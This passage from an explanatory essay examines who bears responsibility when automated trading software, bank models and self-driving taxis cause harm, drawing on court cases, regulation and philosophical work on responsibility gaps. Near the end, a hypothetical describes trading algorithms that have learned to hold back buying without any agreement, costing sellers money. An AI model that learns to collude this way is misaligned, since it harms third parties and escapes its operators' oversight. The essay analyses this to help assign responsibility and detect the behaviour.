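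Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew, because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input and did only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he had written it knowing, actually or constructively, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

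Boonen had first set a much higher fallback price, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that the exchange could run out of orders but thought a sale at that price unlikely. The majority also thought that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable to B2C2 for cancelling them.

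Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would not harm anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in the meantime.

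The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, since nobody can escape a deal just because it looks absurd the next day. But it may put a programmer who has thought little about rare events in a stronger position than one who has thought about them carefully. Mance's test avoids this problem, but it would be harder to apply to less extreme prices, such as one twice the market rate, which a sudden shortage might explain.

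### Why trained models are harder to judge

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but an ordinary trained model would already raise a difficulty. If B2C2 had trained a neural network on past orders, the network might also have quoted a price of 10 bitcoin when the exchange was nearly empty, but no one would have chosen that number. A court would find that the developers had picked the data and the loss function, but those choices would be little evidence of what they expected to happen on an empty exchange.

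A trained network whose parameters no longer change also usually gives the same output for the same input, but this determinism does not solve the problem. The majority's test worked because one man had chosen the price and could explain why. With a trained model, one team may select the data, another train the network and a third connect it to the market, and perhaps none of them knows what it will do in rare conditions.

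The majority also considered what people learned after the programming, so test results could become the best evidence. If B2C2's staff had seen the network quote a price of 10 bitcoin in a simulation and left it running to profit from other people's errors, Quoine would have had a much stronger case. A rule based only on actual knowledge would reward firms for testing less. Courts can counter this by asking what a reasonable developer would have known, because an exchange with hardly any orders is an obvious case to simulate.

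### What supervisors expect

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risk of relying on models. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism by objective experts who understand the model, are independent enough to judge it and have the standing to get it changed. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the error had the expertise but could not overrule the chairman.

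Under the new guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes examining the model's assumptions and data and comparing its output with actual outcomes. The bank should also keep monitoring the model once it is in use and make clear who is responsible for each stage of its life. It should do the same for a model it buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the timing vary with the model and its use.

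The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and would not have applied to AXA Rosenberg or Two Sigma, which were investment advisers. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so it probably would not have applied to Knight's order router either.

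Generative AI is outside its scope as well, so a bank that asks a language model to rate headlines gets little specific help from it. The OCC, one of the three agencies, said in an April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that all three planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Firms that send orders to a market face binding rules. In the United States, the rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that are clearly erroneous or exceed preset financial limits. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive and a detailed regulation on algorithmic trading have applied since January 2018. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has added requirements for managing computer failures.

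| | US bank guidance (2026) | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Experts who can challenge the model | Review of controls at least once a year | Yearly self-assessment and validation |
| Records | Documentation and a list of models | Written description of controls | Who made and approved each material software change, and when |
| Limits and shut-off | Possible limits on a model's use | Automatic blocks on orders | Automatic limits, and a way to cancel all open orders at once |
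| Responsible people | Clear roles for each stage | Chief executive certifies the controls | A person chosen by senior management authorises deployment |
| Binding | No | Yes | Yes |

Rules like these work only if firms apply them to the right risks. Before its 2012 failure, Knight had reviewed its controls mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

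These rules might not have prevented Zillow's losses. An independent expert might have warned that its forecasts were too uncertain for the number of houses it was buying, but managers could still have gone ahead.

### Model builder, manager and client

If a portfolio manager who reviews a model's forecasts is like a supervising driver, the person who built the model is like the carmaker. The client is more like a passenger, except that she has agreed to risk losing money. Investors who got worse prices because of Knight are closer to pedestrians, since they had no dealings with the firm.

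A portfolio manager has more time than a driver, but she may have less information. George McGee could have seen the junction on Card Sound Road if he had looked up, but AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion was not visible in a list of recommended shares. A careful manager could still have noticed that too much money was going into a few industries. It would be reasonable to blame her for ignoring that warning, but not for failing to find the error in code she was not allowed to read.

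The law gives a fund's client one advantage over someone injured by a car. An investment adviser in the United States has a fiduciary duty, so it must act in its clients' best interests and tell them all the important facts. This is why Rosenberg's silence was fraud. A carmaker must warn people of dangers and report defects, but it does not have to put a driver's interests ahead of its own.

Contracts also matter more in finance. Suppose a fund manager buys forecasts from an outside company for $200,000 a year, under a contract that limits the company's liability to one year's fee. A coding error in the forecasts costs clients $10 million, and the manager has to repay them because she ignored clear signs of the error. She can recover only $200,000 from the company, even if the company was mostly at fault. Tesla could not have limited its liability to Naibel Benavides's family this way, because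 she had never signed a contract with Tesla.

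## Is anyone responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw?

A contract or an insurance law can settle who pays for a loss even if nobody did anything wrong, but it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. That is hardest to decide when a trained system does something its makers never expected.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some of these cases nobody deserves blame. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

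- We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
- The makers and operators of learning machines lack this knowledge and control over some of what the machines do.
- So we cannot justly blame anyone for those outcomes.

Matthias thinks we know whom to blame when ordinary machines cause harm. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Users have control over a candle because they know roughly what it will do, but they cannot know this about a machine that changes after they buy it.

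One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias also thinks that society cannot simply give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

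The claim about prediction is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. Tesla and Waymo train their driving software before sending it to their fleets, so their engineers can run simulations on the same version that customers' cars will use. The engineers will still miss some situations, but they have far more control than the maker of Matthias's lift.

Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He says that knowing how most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to decide who is responsible. Suppose a company knows that its software makes a dangerous mistake about once in a million miles, and its fleet drives four million miles a week. The company cannot say where the next mistake will happen, but the chance of a week without one is less than 2%. We blame drunk drivers for the people they hit, even though they also do not know in advance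 whom they will hit.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the example of a drunk driver to show that responsibility can come from an earlier choice. The driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

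They also think people have a duty to check a system before relying on it. A pilot should find out whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. She has to rely on engineers and mechanics for much of this, so designers must not make checking unduly difficult.

According to this reply, makers have the necessary knowledge and control when they decide to release the system. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point".

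The reply is weaker when releasing the system was the right decision. Suppose a company tests its cars thoroughly and is open about the risks, and its fleet causes ten deaths a year on roads where human drivers would have caused 40. It would be odd to blame the company for taking a risk that saves 30 lives a year, but ten families have still lost someone. If nobody was careless in those ten cases either, Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for them.

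### Many hands

Some philosophers accept that such gaps exist but deny that learning machines created them. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. Her example, which Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Several programmers and executives had helped develop it, which obscured the key individuals' responsibility.

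Neither the Therac-25 nor Knight Capital's order router was a learning system. At Knight, several people made small mistakes over nine years, and perhaps none of them deserves blame for the resulting loss. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) similarly connects the debate about AI with much older disagreements about what responsibility is.

If the problem is old, companies can use existing remedies, such as making one person responsible for checking how the parts of a system work together. But neural networks make the problem worse, because investigators cannot find a fault by reading a network the way they could by reading Knight's code.

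### Answering for harm without blame

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies into three groups. Some doubt that responsibility gaps exist, as Tigard (2021) does in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Others, including Peter Königs, accept that gaps can occur but see little reason for concern. The third group treats them as a real problem.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks people can be responsible without deserving blame. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer, which means explaining what happened and what care he took, and acknowledging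 his part in it.

Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, but both Carol and Dan owe the victims an explanation. If ten more people had contributed, each of the twelve would owe a full explanation.

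Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He admits that this is a problem too, since victims cannot question everyone who worked on a car, and picking a few people arbitrarily would be unjust.

Kiener does not dispute Matthias's premises about blame, but his account makes the conclusion much less alarming. Victims can get an explanation from the people involved and, under laws like Britain's, money from an insurer, without finding a culprit. Kiener asks those who worry about the gap why they would still need blame. One reason is that people should be able to distinguish bad luck from carelessness. He partly accepts this, since he allows blame when the explanations show that someone was at fault.

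The greater danger is that a company will describe a fault it could have found as unforeseeable, or that the wrong person will be blamed.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation but harms her.

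In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters.

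Safety rules can also put the blame on the human operator. According to Elish, American certification rules treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research has shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but if the pilot fails, only the pilot is at fault under the rules.

Operators do not always get the blame. The technicians who used the Therac-25 could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident. Her cases show how this can happen, but not how often.

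She also discusses the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe, but she wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and its later findings about the operator's phone weaken the example. If we treated every supervisor as a moral crumple zone, people could escape duties they had accepted and were able to carry out, as the operator was.

To judge a supervisor fairly, we need to know whether she had the information, time and training to do the job, and whether the company had reason to expect her to fail. By this standard, it was fair to blame Uber's operator, but less fair that courts punished only her, since Uber had reason to expect such failures.

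### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent responsibility gaps by designing systems to remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Having a person involved is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has almost no control over what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

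Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. One network was trained to distinguish photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well on the photos by detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find out whether a self-driving taxi tracks the reason for stopping at school buses, engineers would have to test whether it waits when children might be crossing and drives on when they are not.

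The reasons a system should track may come from designers or legislators as well as users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should always be able to obey traffic law, but need not follow a driver's personal interpretation of it. By this standard, a car that speeds because its owner chose an assertive profile is tracking the wrong person's reasons. Changing a car's surroundings can also help keep it under meaningful control. For example, engineers could give a separate lane to a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

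Tracing requires at least one person, in design or use, who can understand what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the system and another to understand the responsibility. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its commanders are responsible for using it. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody understands both, so there is a responsibility gap even though the programmers knew all the weapon's limits.

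Having control over a system does not make it safe or good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, he is clearly to blame because he has meaningful control over it.

### A taxi's question and two cautious algorithms

The accounts sometimes conflict over the same event, as with the Waymo taxi in Austin that passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a query from the car about the bus's signals.

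Suppose two competing funds use trading algorithms that have learned to hold back, like those in Dou and colleagues' simulations. In the earlier example of a share worth $112, each fund buys 3,500 shares instead of 4,000. The price rises only to $107 instead of $108, so people who sell to the funds get $1 less per share. The funds' staff didn't intend this and don't know about it.

| Account | The taxi in Austin | The trading algorithms |
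|---|---|---|
| Matthias's gap | No gap, because Waymo could expect agents to make some mistakes | A gap, if the funds could not have predicted the behaviour |
| Responsibility for the risk | Waymo, if it relied too heavily on one answer | The funds, if they skipped a test that would have revealed it |
| Kiener's answerability | The agent, designers and managers, if a child had been hurt | The funds, if they had an obligation to guard against this harm |
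| Moral crumple zone | The agent, if she takes all the blame | Unlikely, because no supervisor stands out |
| Tracking | Failed on this occasion | Met for the funds' aim of profit, but not for the public's interest in competition |
| Tracing | Fails if nobody both understood how the taxi used answers and accepted responsibility | Fails unless someone was able to discover the behaviour |

In the taxi case, Kiener would find many people answerable if someone had been injured, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might find a gap in responsibility. The agent may have known that she was responsible for her answer but not that a "No" would send the taxi past the bus. An engineer may have known what a "No" would do but assumed that the agent was responsible for the decision. Tracing is more useful to Waymo because it suggests telling agents what the taxi will do with each answer.

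The accounts disagree about whether anyone in the trading case has done something wrong. Everyone who works on a self-driving car has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. Traders must not agree with competitors to hold back, but it is much less clear that they must check whether their algorithms have learned to hold back without an agreement. This uncertainty about the funds' duties is the main reason a gap in responsibility is more likely in the trading case. Regulators could narrow the gap by requiring firms to run Dou and colleagues' test, in which one algorithm places an unusually large order.

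### What records let an investigator establish

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with those of epistemic gaps (gaps in knowledge) and control misalignments. Better records can help with epistemic gaps, but they cannot give a remote agent more control over a taxi.

If a firm records who approved each objective and what evidence they had, an investigator can establish who made the decision and what they knew. European trading rules already require such a record for material software changes. Recording approvals could also ease Kiener's problem of having too many answerable people. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do, and argues that such a declaration lets others hold a person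 answerable without singling them out arbitrarily.

A manager who signs off on a change can be blamed for behaviour she had little control over, a problem known as a moral crumple zone. If she has to approve 200 changes a week, she would need more than 33 hours just to read them at ten minutes each. The approval record should therefore show how long she had, what she could test and whether she had the power to refuse.

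A log of parameter changes shows who changed what, and when. If a firm also keeps the old versions of a model, investigators can run the old and new versions on the same market data and measure the effect of a change. At Two Sigma, where staff could alter some parameters without approval, this comparison would separate the effect of the changes from ordinary market losses. For a neural network, engineers also need to keep the training data. They can then retrain the network without a suspect group of clips and see whether the behaviour disappears, although this is expensive and may change other behaviour too.

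Logs of a system's operation have already helped investigators in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB had the exact question put to the agent, and her answer, within two months. Without that record, investigators might have looked for a fault in the taxi's detection of school buses. They also need to know what was on the agent's screen to learn why she answered "No". The full investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

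Recordings cannot settle every claim. After a Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, the company said that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The NTSB's preliminary findings, which draw on cameras at the school and on the taxi, also put the taxi's initial speed at 17 mph. But cameras cannot confirm the 14 mph figure, because it comes from a model of a hypothetical driver. An investigator would have to examine the model's assumptions, such as how quickly that driver reacts.

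A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that writes one before release leaves a record of which dangers it considered and what it assumed. Suppose Waymo had assumed that agents answer questions about school buses correctly 99.9% of the time. If a sample of 1,000 answers contained 20 mistakes instead of the expected one, investigators would know the assumption was wrong.

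If a safety case leaves out a danger, the team may have overlooked it or chosen not to mention it. Investigators can then ask whether a careful team would have included it. Like a safety case, Tesla's application for European exemptions records a known danger. It states that safety drivers had to intervene at about 7% of stop signs, so Tesla could not later call such failures unforeseen.

**Incident disclosure.** Incident reports help establish when a company learned of a fault, and so when an unforeseen behaviour became an accepted one. They also let outsiders check whether a repair worked. Waymo had disclosed when it finished installing its school-bus fix, so NHTSA could count the incidents that followed, as it did in the recall query described in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

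Disclosure works better when outsiders have independent evidence. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its report to NHTSA, but cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo's violations whether or not the company reported them. Investors seldom have such evidence. A person who gets $107 for a share instead of $108 has no way of noticing, and AXA Rosenberg's clients learned of the error in its model only after SEC examiners had arrived at the firm. Investigators in finance therefore depend much more on firms' own records.
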